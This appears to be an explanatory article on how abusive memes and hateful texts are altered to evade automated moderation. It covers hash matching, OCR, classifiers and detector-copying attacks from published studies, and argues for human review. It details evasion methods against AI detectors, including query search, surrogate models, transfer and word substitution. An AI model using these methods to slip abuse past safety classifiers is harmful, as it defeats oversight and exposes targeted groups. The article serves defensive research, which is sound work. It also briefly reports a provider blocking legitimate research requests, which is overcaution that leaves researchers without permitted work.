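# Altering abusive memes to evade automated moderation, and the case for human review

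## How memes are moderated automatically, and where evasion enters

In research on online abuse, a meme is an image with a short text on it, and its message often depends on both. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their race, religion, sex or disability, and the large social platforms have rules against those. The platforms receive far more posts than people could inspect, so software makes most of the moderation decisions. Anyone who wants to post abuse therefore has a reason to find out what the software misses.

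*GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI models detect hatefulness, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and general harmfulness in 6,626 memes. In the ethics section, Lin, Luo and colleagues warn that malicious people might try to "reverse-engineer memes that could evade detection", and that "human moderation is essential to prevent such occurrences". Strictly, an evader would reverse-engineer the detector and then alter the meme. The warning implies that someone who studies a detector can get abuse past it, and that people will catch what the detector misses. Both claims can be tested, but the paper's experiments settle neither, because they measure how well models judge memes that nobody has altered to fool them.

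### The route of a single meme

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook's AI researchers, uses a mild substitute for real hate, the words "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. This section describes what typically happens when a user uploads a meme built the same way but abusive enough to break the rules. Platforms differ in detail, and the particulars here come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

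The system begins by comparing the picture with images that reviewers have already banned. It computes a perceptual hash, a short code designed so that near-identical images get near-identical codes, and looks for a match among stored codes. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation, describes how Meta runs a bank of these codes. Reviewers choose which images to bank, and for some policies two of them must agree. The system then stores each image's hash under the relevant policy. When a post matches, the system can delete it, put a warning screen over it or, if the bank holds images that reviewers have cleared, leave it alone. Meta can scan pictures at upload or search existing posts.

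Matching detects copies very well but doesn't assess meaning, so it misses new memes. To repost a banned meme undetected, a person has to alter the picture until its code no longer resembles the stored code, while keeping it recognisable to a human viewer. Most changes to the picture as a whole are meant to evade this stage.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software then extracts the caption from the image as text for other models to judge. If OCR misreads or misses the caption, even an excellent text model will judge the wrong words or none. Some evaders therefore try to alter the lettering in ways that people can read easily but software cannot. This weakness matters less than it once did, because a system that also analyzes the image itself may catch words that OCR got wrong or missed. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text,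 and reports that the image-only version beat the text-only version by a large margin. This is probably because the caption is part of the picture and CLIP can partly read it.

The picture and the text then go to a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. Some classifiers process only words, some only images, and some both together. People can try to evade a classifier in three ways. They can replace telltale words with coded ones or unusual spellings. They can make slight, deliberate changes to the input that push the model towards a wrong answer; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They can also imply the abuse, so that neither the words nor the picture is objectionable on its own.

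Vision-language models, which are general AI models that take images and text and answer in text, increasingly do the scoring. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased introduction of more advanced AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online and can interpret regional code words, emoji and slang. If they do this reliably in practice, some of the easier wording tricks will stop working. However, Meta's early results cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, not hateful memes. Providers of general models may also block requests to assess abusive memes. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of a comparison of meme detectors because the company's server blocked over 30% of the requests as harmful.

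At Meta, one model scores a post and a separate system uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The system acts only on scores above set thresholds, so a meme that scores below all of them appears on the platform. For most kinds of violation, Meta (2023) says that more than 90% of the rule-breaking content it acted on was found by its technology before any user reported it. This figure leaves out memes that got past the system and stayed up.

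Posts that the software cannot settle go to human review. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as the typical case, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. A reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge takes the post from a queue and can pass it up to specialists. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that Meta was also using language models to take posts out of these queues when the models were highly confident that nothing was wrong, which frees reviewers for harder cases. An alteration that leads such a model to clear an abusive meme could keep it from ever reaching a reviewer.

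User reports and appeals are the last chance to catch a meme that automated screening has missed, but how much they catch varies. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes an Instagram post from September 2020 in which a cartoon character recites false claims denying the Holocaust. Users reported the post six times. Automation handled four of the reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report under a policy meant to reduce reviewers' workload during the pandemic. Human reviewers assessed the other two, in October 2020 and May 2023, and left the post up both times, although by the second review Meta's rules had explicitly banned Holocaust denial for more than two years. The person who made the 2023 report appealed, and automation closed the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board took the case. The second reviewer's reasons are unknown because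 Meta does not require its front-line reviewers to record why they leave a post up.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The cartoon was a false negative, meaning abusive content that the system passed. A false positive is acceptable content that the system flags. Every threshold sets a trade-off between the two. The invented figures below describe a platform that receives 10,000 memes, 100 of them abusive, and a classifier that scores each meme from 0 to 1.

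| Threshold | Abusive memes flagged | Abusive memes passed (false negatives) | Acceptable memes flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 400 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 90% |

At the lowest threshold, the system flags nearly all the abusive memes, but also so many harmless jokes that the abuse is hard to pick out. Raising the threshold to its highest setting makes wrong flags rare, but the system then misses more than half the abuse. Because acceptable memes outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, even a small error rate on acceptable memes produces many false positives.

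Now suppose evaders find an alteration that lowers the score of every abusive meme by 0.2. With the threshold at 0.7, the system flags only the abusive memes that would have scored above 0.9 unaltered, so the number it catches drops from 70 to 45. The platform can get back to 70 by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but the number of acceptable memes it flags then rises from 80 to 400. Evasion can therefore do damage even when the platform responds to it, because the response also affects ordinary users.

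In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. Meta had estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off that would reduce wrongful removals but meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March. Over the same months, its measure of the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly, for which Meta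 cited only a spike in sharing. The company had also switched off some automated systems and added layers of review, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the higher confidence thresholds.

More recent figures from Meta look better, but they don't measure false negatives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that around 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by the middle of the year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in one quarter of 2025. The invented classifier in the bottom row of the table nearly matches the first of these results, with 90% of its flags correct, and easily meets the second, with 5 wrong flags in 10,000 memes, yet it misses 55 out of 100 abusive memes. Meta's prevalence estimates come closer to measuring what moderation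 misses, but they depend on labelled samples, and Meta attributes one apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trained reviewers. The estimates would also miss abuse disguised well enough to fool whoever labels the sample.

The hash bank fails differently, by repeating a single human mistake. In the Colombian case, a reviewer had wrongly banked a cartoon criticising police violence, and the system then removed copies of it across Facebook. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210. The successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the matter. Looser matching would catch more altered copies of banned memes, but it would also spread errors like this one further.

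Another weakness of thresholds is that they help only if a model's confidence reflects whether it is right. In their work on ExPO-HM, Mei and colleagues measured how undecided a model remained after writing out its explanation, on a scale where zero is complete certainty. After standard reinforcement learning, the model averaged 0.278 when it was right and 0.226 when it was wrong, so it was slightly surer of its mistakes. A platform that sent the doubtful cases to human reviewers would have sent the wrong ones. After the researchers added a reward for confident correct answers and a penalty for confident errors, the averages fell to 0.019 when the model was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. The model was now surer of its correct answers, but both averages were close to zero, which means it was still nearly certain about many of its remaining mistakes.

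### Why memes are hard

A basic problem for automated moderation is that a meme's insult may exist only in the combination of its text and image. In the skunk meme, the sentence is a compliment and the photograph is an animal portrait. A classifier that has learned which words and which pictures tend to go with abuse flags neither.

Kiela and colleagues built their dataset to expose classifiers of that sort. They collected over a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States, then filtered them and removed duplicates, leaving 162,000 memes. Annotators kept the English ones without other violations and dropped any that contained slurs, since a classifier could detect those from the text alone. They searched for a licensed stock photograph that would preserve the meaning of each of the roughly 46,000 remaining memes, discarded the memes for which they found none, and rebuilt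 the rest with the new pictures. Three trained annotators rated each meme for hatefulness. Specialists settled serious disagreements, and memes that the specialists also disagreed on were discarded. The final dataset has exactly 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

Finally, for as many of the hateful memes as they could, the annotators made benign confounders, which are harmless memes that differ from the hateful one only in the image or only in the text. In the skunk meme, replacing the skunk with roses makes the compliment sincere, and changing the caption to a remark about how skunks smell makes the meme a plain statement of fact. A text-only model receives the same text with the skunk and with the roses, so it classifies both memes the same way and gets one wrong. An image-only model likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong. In the test set, 40%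 of the memes were hateful only through the combination of image and text, 10% were hateful in the image or text alone, 40% were benign confounders, and 10% were ordinary harmless memes.

Models handled this poorly in 2020. Half the test set was hateful, so guessing would score 50%. The image-only models got about 52% right, a text-only model 59.2%, and the best model that combined image and text 64.73%. Human annotators got 84.7%.

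Those figures are out of date. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.1% accuracy for a fairly small vision-language model trained further on the same data, less than three points below the human score. ExPO-HM reached 81.1 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Its base model scored between 59.8 and 65.9 without the extra training. Results vary widely for general models used without further training. The 2025 fine-tuning paper gives OpenAI's GPT-4o 65.0% accuracy on these memes, while *PEST* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 80.25% for the same model when the prompt included a few labelled examples. The two measures should be close on a balanced test set, so most of that gap probably comes from how the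 researchers used the model.

The high scores belong mostly to models that had trained on thousands of memes from the same collection, but evaders can post other kinds of meme. The scores therefore don't show that machines now moderate memes almost as well as people do. When Mei and colleagues applied their method to another model, LLaVA, it scored 80.9% on the Hateful Memes data after training on that collection. It scored 65.2% when it had trained instead on HarMeme, a set of political memes about COVID-19, and could only consult labelled examples from Hateful Memes. Newer general models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several on HarMeme's 354 test memes with no special training. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 separated harmful from harmless memes barely better than chance.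 The small model from the 2025 fine-tuning work had reached 88.1% after training on HarMeme.

The Hateful Memes test also leaves out much of what an evader would attack. It supplies the caption as text, so it does not test OCR. It contains almost no slurs to disguise, and its pictures are clean stock photographs. Nobody who made the memes was trying to get them past a detector. A good score is evidence that a model can interpret words and picture together when both are intact, which a moderation system needs, but it gives little idea of how well the model would handle deliberate evasion.

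### What counts as evasion

Meta illustrates a related problem with three images: a misleading headline about public health, a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A system should treat the screenshot like the original and the corrected headline differently. This is difficult using measures of visual similarity, because the correction may well change fewer pixels than the menu bar does.

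Evasion deliberately changes a meme's surface while keeping its abusive message. A benign confounder is a meme in which a small change has removed the offence. A model that learns to ignore small differences in order to resist evasion therefore risks flagging harmless memes along with the abusive ones they resemble.

An altered meme should count as evasion only if the detector passes it but would have flagged the original, and people still understand the abusive message. This excludes captions too distorted to read, which a study that counts only the detector's failures would count as successes, and changes that make the meme harmless. Not every false negative is evasion either. The Holocaust-denial cartoon that stayed up for years may have been evasion or just bad moderation. An assessment that the Oversight Board commissioned found that determined users alter spellings and use cartoons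 to imply what they avoid saying outright. But no detector is on record as having flagged a plainer version of that post, and two human reviewers also passed it.

The strict definition of evasion requires that people still understand the altered meme, but it does not specify which people. An alteration might be clear to the group that shares the meme but mean nothing to a reviewer in another country with a queue to get through. It still counts as evasion because the intended audience understands it, but sending the meme to that reviewer would not help.

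## How outsiders learn what a detector will miss

People who post abuse can usually judge whether their audience will understand an altered meme, but they cannot easily tell whether a detector will catch it, because platforms do not publish the detector's exact rule. Reverse-engineering a detector means inferring something about that hidden rule from the available evidence. Evaders rarely need to recover the whole rule, since one alteration that works is enough.

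### Searching for a hidden rule

Suppose a system gives every item a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above a hidden threshold of 0.7. An outsider can submit an item with any score and see whether the system flags it. At first the outsider knows only that the threshold is between 0 and 1. A good plan is to test the midpoint of the remaining interval each time.

| Query | Score tried | Result | The threshold must lie between |
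|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | passed | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | flagged | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | passed | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | passed | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | flagged | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Each query halves the interval, so *k* queries shrink it to 1/2ᵏ of its original width. Five queries leave an uncertainty of about 0.03, and ten leave less than 0.001.

A real detector is harder to search because nobody can choose a meme's score directly. People can only change words, letters or parts of a picture, without knowing how much each change affects the score. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes this problem mathematically, using spam filters as its example. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's adversary starts with only one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns more by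 sending further messages and seeing which are blocked.

The adversary also has a cost function, which measures how much each change spoils the message. If *y* is the message that the spammer would ideally send and *x* is an altered version, the cost of *x* is

a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − yₙ|,

where each term covers one of the message's *n* features, such as the presence of a word, and each *a* is the price of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would cost more than removing most other words. The adversary's task is to find a message that the filter passes at the lowest possible cost, or at a cost within some fixed multiple of the lowest. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description. For someone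 posting abusive memes, the cost is lost clarity or force.

Some rules are very hard to learn this way. If a filter passes only two messages, an adversary who knows one can only guess at the other. Linear classifiers, which many spam filters used, are much easier to learn. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature's weight is the same whatever else the message contains, so an outsider can study the features one at a time.

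When features can vary continuously, the adversary starts with the blocked message and changes its features one by one to match the message that passed. The result must switch within *n* queries, leaving the adversary with two messages that differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Repeatedly halving the gap between them, as in the table, yields a message almost exactly on the boundary. From there, the adversary varies each of the other features alone. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed to switch the result. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and extra precision takes few additional queries. Once the adversary knows the weights, the best evasion is to change only the feature with the highest weight relative to how much the adversary minds changing it.

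Words are harder to study than continuous features because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that, for a linear classifier with such features, determining whether a given feature ever affects the result is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But an adversary can do well without this knowledge. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a message that passes and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, keeping the new version whenever it still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message provably contains no more than twice the minimum number of changes. Keeping most of the rule secret is therefore weak protection, because near-optimal evasion requires only partial knowledge of it.

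Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could search only 23,000 dictionary words or, in other runs, lists of 1,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a feature that switched the result. In more than half of the remaining runs, the final message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst result needed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and word list, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyze, and they note that knowledge of the subject could greatly reduce the number of queries.

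*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a wider class of rules, those in which either the flagged items or the passed items form a region without dents or holes. It also shows that the adversary can find close to the smallest change that evades detection without mapping the boundary between flagged and passed items. The neural networks that now moderate memes generally don't produce such regions, so the guarantees do not cover them, and how much an outsider can learn about them has to be tested by experiment.

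### Sources of knowledge

Outsiders can query a social platform's detector by posting something and seeing whether it stays up. A removal notice confirms the result and may name the rule that the post broke, which narrows down what the detector reacted to. Demotion reveals less because the person who posted may not notice it. Even simple feedback can be enough to evade current models. In *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), software that rewrote Chinese texts in response to moderation results got 80.3% of them past leading language models after twelve rounds.

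A score is more useful to an evader than a yes or no. If a linear classifier returns its total score, a person can change one feature and learn its weight from the difference after a single query, without repeated halving. Some moderation tools, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, return scores because the websites using them need scores to set their own thresholds.

Evaders can also prepare with little or no contact with the target. If the training data is public, they can train a similar classifier on it and practise on that. If the system uses a freely available model to process images, they can study that model directly. They can also collect the detector's outputs for many ordinary items and train a copy on them, which requires little contact after the initial collection. All three approaches depend on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model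 to fool another. When transfer is strong, evaders can make their failed attempts in private and submit only the finished version to the platform.

### What each kind of knowledge was worth

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct measurement for memes. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, attacked six models that Facebook's researchers had built as baselines for the Hateful Memes data. Three had an image component trained together with the rest of the model. The other three used a public object detector, which finds and labels things in pictures, without further training.

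Evtimov and colleagues compared five attackers who differed in what they knew. To keep the altered image close to the original, none of them could change any pixel value by more than a small fixed amount. This limit was meant to preserve the meme's meaning, but the paper reports no test with human viewers. Among the memes that a model had originally classified correctly, the researchers calculated the share that it got wrong after the alteration.

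| What the attacker has | How the attacker chooses the change | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise and no access | Adds random noise | About 5–8% |
| Expertise but no access | Uses public image classifiers as stand-ins | 12–17% |
| The training dataset | Trains a similar model and attacks that | 44% |
| The public image component | Makes the picture resemble a harmless one to that component | 45% |
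| The whole model | Calculates how each pixel affects the result | At least 98% for models with their own image component, 24% for models with the public one |

Random noise, the baseline, changed the pixels as much as the more skilled attacks did but flipped few decisions, so the attacks in the lower rows work mostly because the attacker knows which changes will mislead the detector. Expertise alone added fairly little. Attacks became much more effective when the attacker had the training data or the image component, neither of which is necessarily secret. Researchers publish datasets so that others can compare models on them, and developers reuse public components because training their own is expensive.

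The attack through the image component used the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes data. When a hateful meme shared its caption with a harmless one, the attacker adjusted the hateful meme's picture until the public component produced nearly the same output for both pictures. The rest of the model then received almost the same input as for the harmless meme, though a person would still see the hateful one. The attacker needed no information about the rest of the model. Evtimov and colleagues explain in a shorter workshop version of the paper that only 483 test memes had a suitable counterpart, so the 45% applies to those.

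The 24% figure for full access understates the risk. Anyone who has the whole model also has its image component, so full access must be at least as useful to an attacker as access to the component alone. The figure is low because the public object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards most of them, and the researchers could not calculate the effect of each pixel through that step. They used an indirect method instead and call the result a lower bound. Despite the low figure, models with public components were easier to attack in practice, because an attacker could download the relevant part, whereas a similar success rate against the other three models required the training data.

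Changing the caption worked less well than changing the image, which is a little surprising because these models relied heavily on the text. The researchers altered individual characters, mostly within a limit meant to keep the text readable. Small random changes flipped 9–15% of correct decisions. An attacker who had the training dataset and could test changes on a similar model flipped 16–19%. An attacker with full access flipped 25–30%, and scrambling the caption without any limit did about as well. The scrambled captions were unreadable, so those flips do not count as evasion.

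Changing both the image and the caption worked best. An attacker with only the training dataset used a combined attack to flip 73% of the correct decisions made by the worst-affected model and 67% of those made by the second worst.

For real moderation, the study is better evidence of how the attackers rank than of the exact percentages. The models classified only 59–63% of the test memes correctly before any alteration, not much better than guessing. A model that starts at 60% and loses 44% of its correct decisions ends up at about 34%, but a person posting hateful memes would have got many of them past it unaltered. Models this weak may also be easier to fool than good ones. The researchers also report a single figure for hateful memes altered to pass as harmless and harmless memes altered to be classified as hateful. Only the first kind of change helps an evader, and its success rate could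 be higher or lower than the combined figure.

The 12–17% flipped by skilled attackers without access is not an upper limit for today's systems. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used the responses of an open vision-language model to decide where to alter images, and report success rates of up to 93% against commercial models that they had not queried. This result comes from a general test of image understanding, but it suggests that transfer remains a serious problem even for much stronger models.

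### Copying a detector

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who copies a text detector from its answers, which Evtimov and colleagues did not do. They had six language models generate texts about 34 identity groups and labelled the texts by hand. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts. For the attacks, they chose 120 hateful texts that the detectors Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate (an open model) all flagged. The simulated attacker did not know how the detectors worked but could see their labels and scores.

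The researchers first attacked each detector directly. The most effective method replaced influential words with others of similar meaning and got about 97% of the texts past each detector. It took between 207 and 329 queries per text on average, and most attacks used the majority of their queries to find the influential words. Lowd and Meek described the same kind of search, but here the attacker could see scores and the detectors were not linear.

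That attack success rate, the share of altered texts that a detector misjudged, is inflated because it counts some texts that had lost their hateful meaning. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 73–93% of the texts altered by this method were still equally hateful, depending on the detector. The others had changed mostly because the method replaced the words for the targeted group. A restricted version that left those words alone still succeeded 85–96% of the time, and at least 95% of the sampled texts kept their meaning.

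Shen and colleagues then trained a smaller language model to copy each detector, using the detector's answers to several thousand texts. On texts held back from training, the copies agreed with the detectors 93–96% of the time. The researchers altered each hateful text until it got past the copy, then submitted it to the real detector once. Between 21% and 50% of the texts got through.

A high agreement rate is a poor guide to how useful a copy is for evasion. A copy with 95% agreement gives an attacker at best an even chance because the agreement figure describes ordinary texts, most of which are probably easy to classify. An attacker searches for unusual texts that the copy gets wrong, and the original doesn't make all of the same mistakes. The more an attack relies on mistakes specific to the copy, the less likely it is to work on the original.

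The attacker accepts this lower success rate in exchange for sending the detector fewer queries. Training a copy took about 5,800 queries, and the direct attack on Perspective took 329 per text, so copying starts to save queries after about 18 texts. That would help an organized campaign but not someone who wants to post a single message. Shen and colleagues also found that preparing a text was 13 to 21 times faster with a copy for the two commercial services, where each query takes time to travel over the internet. For TweetHate, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, copying was slightly slower than attacking the detector directly.

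Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiments. On the same 120 texts, most attack success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within a percentage point of the originals. However, they found that Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to select texts flagged by OpenAI's detector than to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as successful attacks before anyone altered them. On a new random sample of 120 texts, success rates against OpenAI's detector and TweetHate fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the attacks stayed much the same. Some of that fall may be due to chance because the sample was small.

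The results on copying also held up, even though OpenAI had by then replaced the detector that Shen and colleagues had attacked. The new copies agreed with their targets 92–95% of the time, and on the fresh sample, between 21% and 52% of the texts altered to fool the copies also fooled the targets.

The newer OpenAI detector, omni-moderation, resisted direct attacks only slightly better than its predecessor. Becker and colleagues put the average difference in success rates at about five percentage points. But they averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, and one attack became more successful. Counting that increase against the newer detector, the average improvement across the six attacks was about four points. The success rate of the restricted word-replacement attack, which best preserves the hateful meaning, fell the most, from 95.5% to 82.5%. The success rate of the least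 successful attack, which only misspells words, fell from 72.8% to 71.1%. Becker and colleagues tested the September 2024 version, so OpenAI may have improved it further since then. They conclude from these results that human moderation is important, though they did not test whether people would have caught the altered texts.

Neither study shows that evaders could do this equally well on a large social platform. Perspective and OpenAI's service are tools for developers, and they return a score for any text without publishing it. On a platform, testing a text usually means posting it, users see no score, and they can lose their accounts for repeated violations. The results apply more directly to a website that relies on one of these public tools, because an evader can practise on the same detector that will screen the final post.

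### Making a detector harder to learn

An obvious defence is to limit queries. Becker and colleagues kept to the rates that the two services allow free users, which slowed the most successful attack on Perspective to more than five minutes per text, compared with 38 seconds in the original study. But a single account working at that speed could still process over 250 texts a day. Limits on speed do even less to prevent someone from copying a detector, because collecting 5,800 answers takes under two hours at one request per second, which was Perspective's free rate. A cap on total queries would help more, although when Shen and colleagues trained a copy of TweetHate on only 100 answers, 23% of the altered texts still got through, about half the rate of the full copy. An evader can also get around per-account limits by using several accounts.

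Shen and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns of queries. This should work fairly well against direct attacks, which send hundreds of nearly identical texts in a row. Copying a detector is harder to recognize, because the texts can be varied and each goes to the detector only once. An auditor checking whether a detector treats different groups fairly sends the same sort of traffic. Shen and colleagues trained their copies on texts from the benchmark they had built to measure the detectors' accuracy. A service that blocks everyone who submits thousands of abusive texts will also block its auditors.

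Another defence is to reveal less. Without scores, an attacker cannot see whether a change has moved a text closer to the threshold, and most of the attacks in *HateBench* relied on that information. Hiding scores may do little to stop attackers from copying a detector, since Shen and colleagues describe training their copies on the labels that the detectors returned. A platform can go further and not explain why it removed a post, or demote the post without telling anyone. But this secrecy also harms honest users. In the Colombian cartoon case, for example, users could appeal only because they knew that Meta had removed their posts. Platforms also cannot withhold their reasons where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

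Delayed feedback slows any search in which each query depends on the previous result. If a system took a day to respond, the ten halvings in the toy example would take ten days. An outsider could submit 1,023 evenly spaced items at once and learn just as much in one day, but a query limit would stop that. Delay and query limits therefore work better together than separately. However, abuse stays up longer if the platform publishes posts before it responds, and everyone has to wait if it holds posts until then.

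Evtimov and colleagues recommend making image components more robust and reducing transfer between models that share training data. Their results also give platforms a reason to train their own image components on unreleased data. In their study, this would have denied outsiders the two most useful kinds of partial knowledge, leaving only methods that flipped at most 17% of correct decisions. The newer results on transfer suggest that the benefit is now smaller. Private components are also expensive for small platforms, and outside researchers cannot examine them for errors or bias.

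A platform could also use several different models, so that an alteration has to fool all of them. If a meme had a 50% chance of passing each of three detectors, and the chances were independent, it would pass all three only 12.5% of the time. Because alterations transfer between models, the chances are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Extra detectors can also add false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of acceptable memes, three together could flag up to 3%, or almost 300 of the 9,900 acceptable memes on the invented platform described earlier.

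Periodically replacing or retraining the model might make an evader's knowledge out of date. Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 whether what someone learns about a filter today would be useful tomorrow, and left the question open. The answer depends largely on how well alterations that evade the old model work against the new one. Frequent changes also make audits difficult to repeat, and mean that the same joke may pass one week and disappear the next. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the original experiments, so they may have been testing a different detector. Perspective goes out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to check after that.

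## Changing the picture and its lettering

Many people who alter a meme make an ordinary edit without having studied the detector, then post it and see whether it stays up. Whether it does depends on which stage of the system the edit disrupts. Matching, OCR and scoring each work on a different input and fail in different ways. A message hidden inside a larger scene can get past all three.

### Matching banned pictures

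Software that computes a perceptual hash first discards most of the picture's detail. In a simple version, it shrinks the picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares and compares each square with the average brightness. Lighter squares become 1s and darker squares become 0s, which gives a 16-bit code. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality hardly changes which squares are light, so the code stays almost the same. Either edit would completely change an ordinary hash, the kind used to check whether two files are identical.

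To compare two pictures, the system counts the positions at which their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. It treats the pictures as a match if the distance is no higher than a chosen limit. The codes in this table are invented.

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the banned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 1110 1100 1000 0011 | 0 |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1110 1100 1001 0011 | 1 |
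| Screenshot of the banned picture | 0110 1110 1000 1010 | 4 |
| Unrelated picture with a similar layout | 1111 1000 1100 0110 | 5 |
| Phone photo of the banned picture on a screen | 0100 0110 1010 1010 | 7 |

No limit catches every copy without also flagging something unrelated. A limit of one bit catches only the first copy, and a limit of four also catches the screenshot, still with no false matches. Catching the phone photo requires a limit of seven, which also flags the unrelated picture.

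False matches increase quickly as the limit is loosened. If unrelated pictures had random 16-bit codes, about 0.03% of them would fall within one bit of the banned picture, 4% within four bits and 40% within seven. Real hashes are longer, which makes chance matches much rarer, but real pictures are not random. Memes are especially prone to false matches because people put many different captions on the same photograph. A harmless joke and an abusive meme may share almost the whole picture, so a limit loose enough to catch edited copies of the abusive one may also catch the joke.

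Researchers have shown that people can deliberately evade perceptual hashes while keeping the picture recognisable. The best-documented real case involves a video, which platforms match much as they match pictures. In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook's statement *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) says the company removed the video and hashed it so that its systems would automatically remove visually similar copies. A second statement, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), reports that in the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them.

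By those figures, Facebook found about four in five of the copies it removed early enough to block them before anyone could see them. The true share was lower, because the figures leave out copies that Facebook had not yet found. Facebook later put its total removals of attack-related material at 4.5 million items, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, though that count may include more than copies of the video.

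Only some of the 300,000 copies were attempts at evasion. Rosen describes a core group who worked together to upload versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television, recording their screens or cutting the video into new formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions but doesn't report how many came from each group. The case therefore shows that edited copies get past matching, but not how often deliberate editing succeeds.

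Facebook's response avoided some of the drawbacks of a looser limit. A platform can add each new version to its bank and catch further copies of it without loosening the match for every other picture. Facebook also shared the versions with other companies through a common database. However, someone has to find a version before a platform can bank it, so banking always lags behind the first upload. For videos that had changed too much to match visually, Facebook compared the soundtracks.

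Facebook's policy made the task simpler than it would be for most memes. It banned every copy of the video, including excerpts in news reports and copies shared to condemn the attack, so its systems did not need to determine why anyone had posted one. With an ordinary abusive meme, a match alone does not show whether someone posted it as an attack or to criticise one. A still picture also has no soundtrack to check when image matching fails. The nearest equivalent is the caption, which the system has to read first.

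### Reading the caption

OCR software first finds the areas of a picture that contain lettering and then identifies the characters in them. A mistake at either step carries over to every later model that relies on the text.

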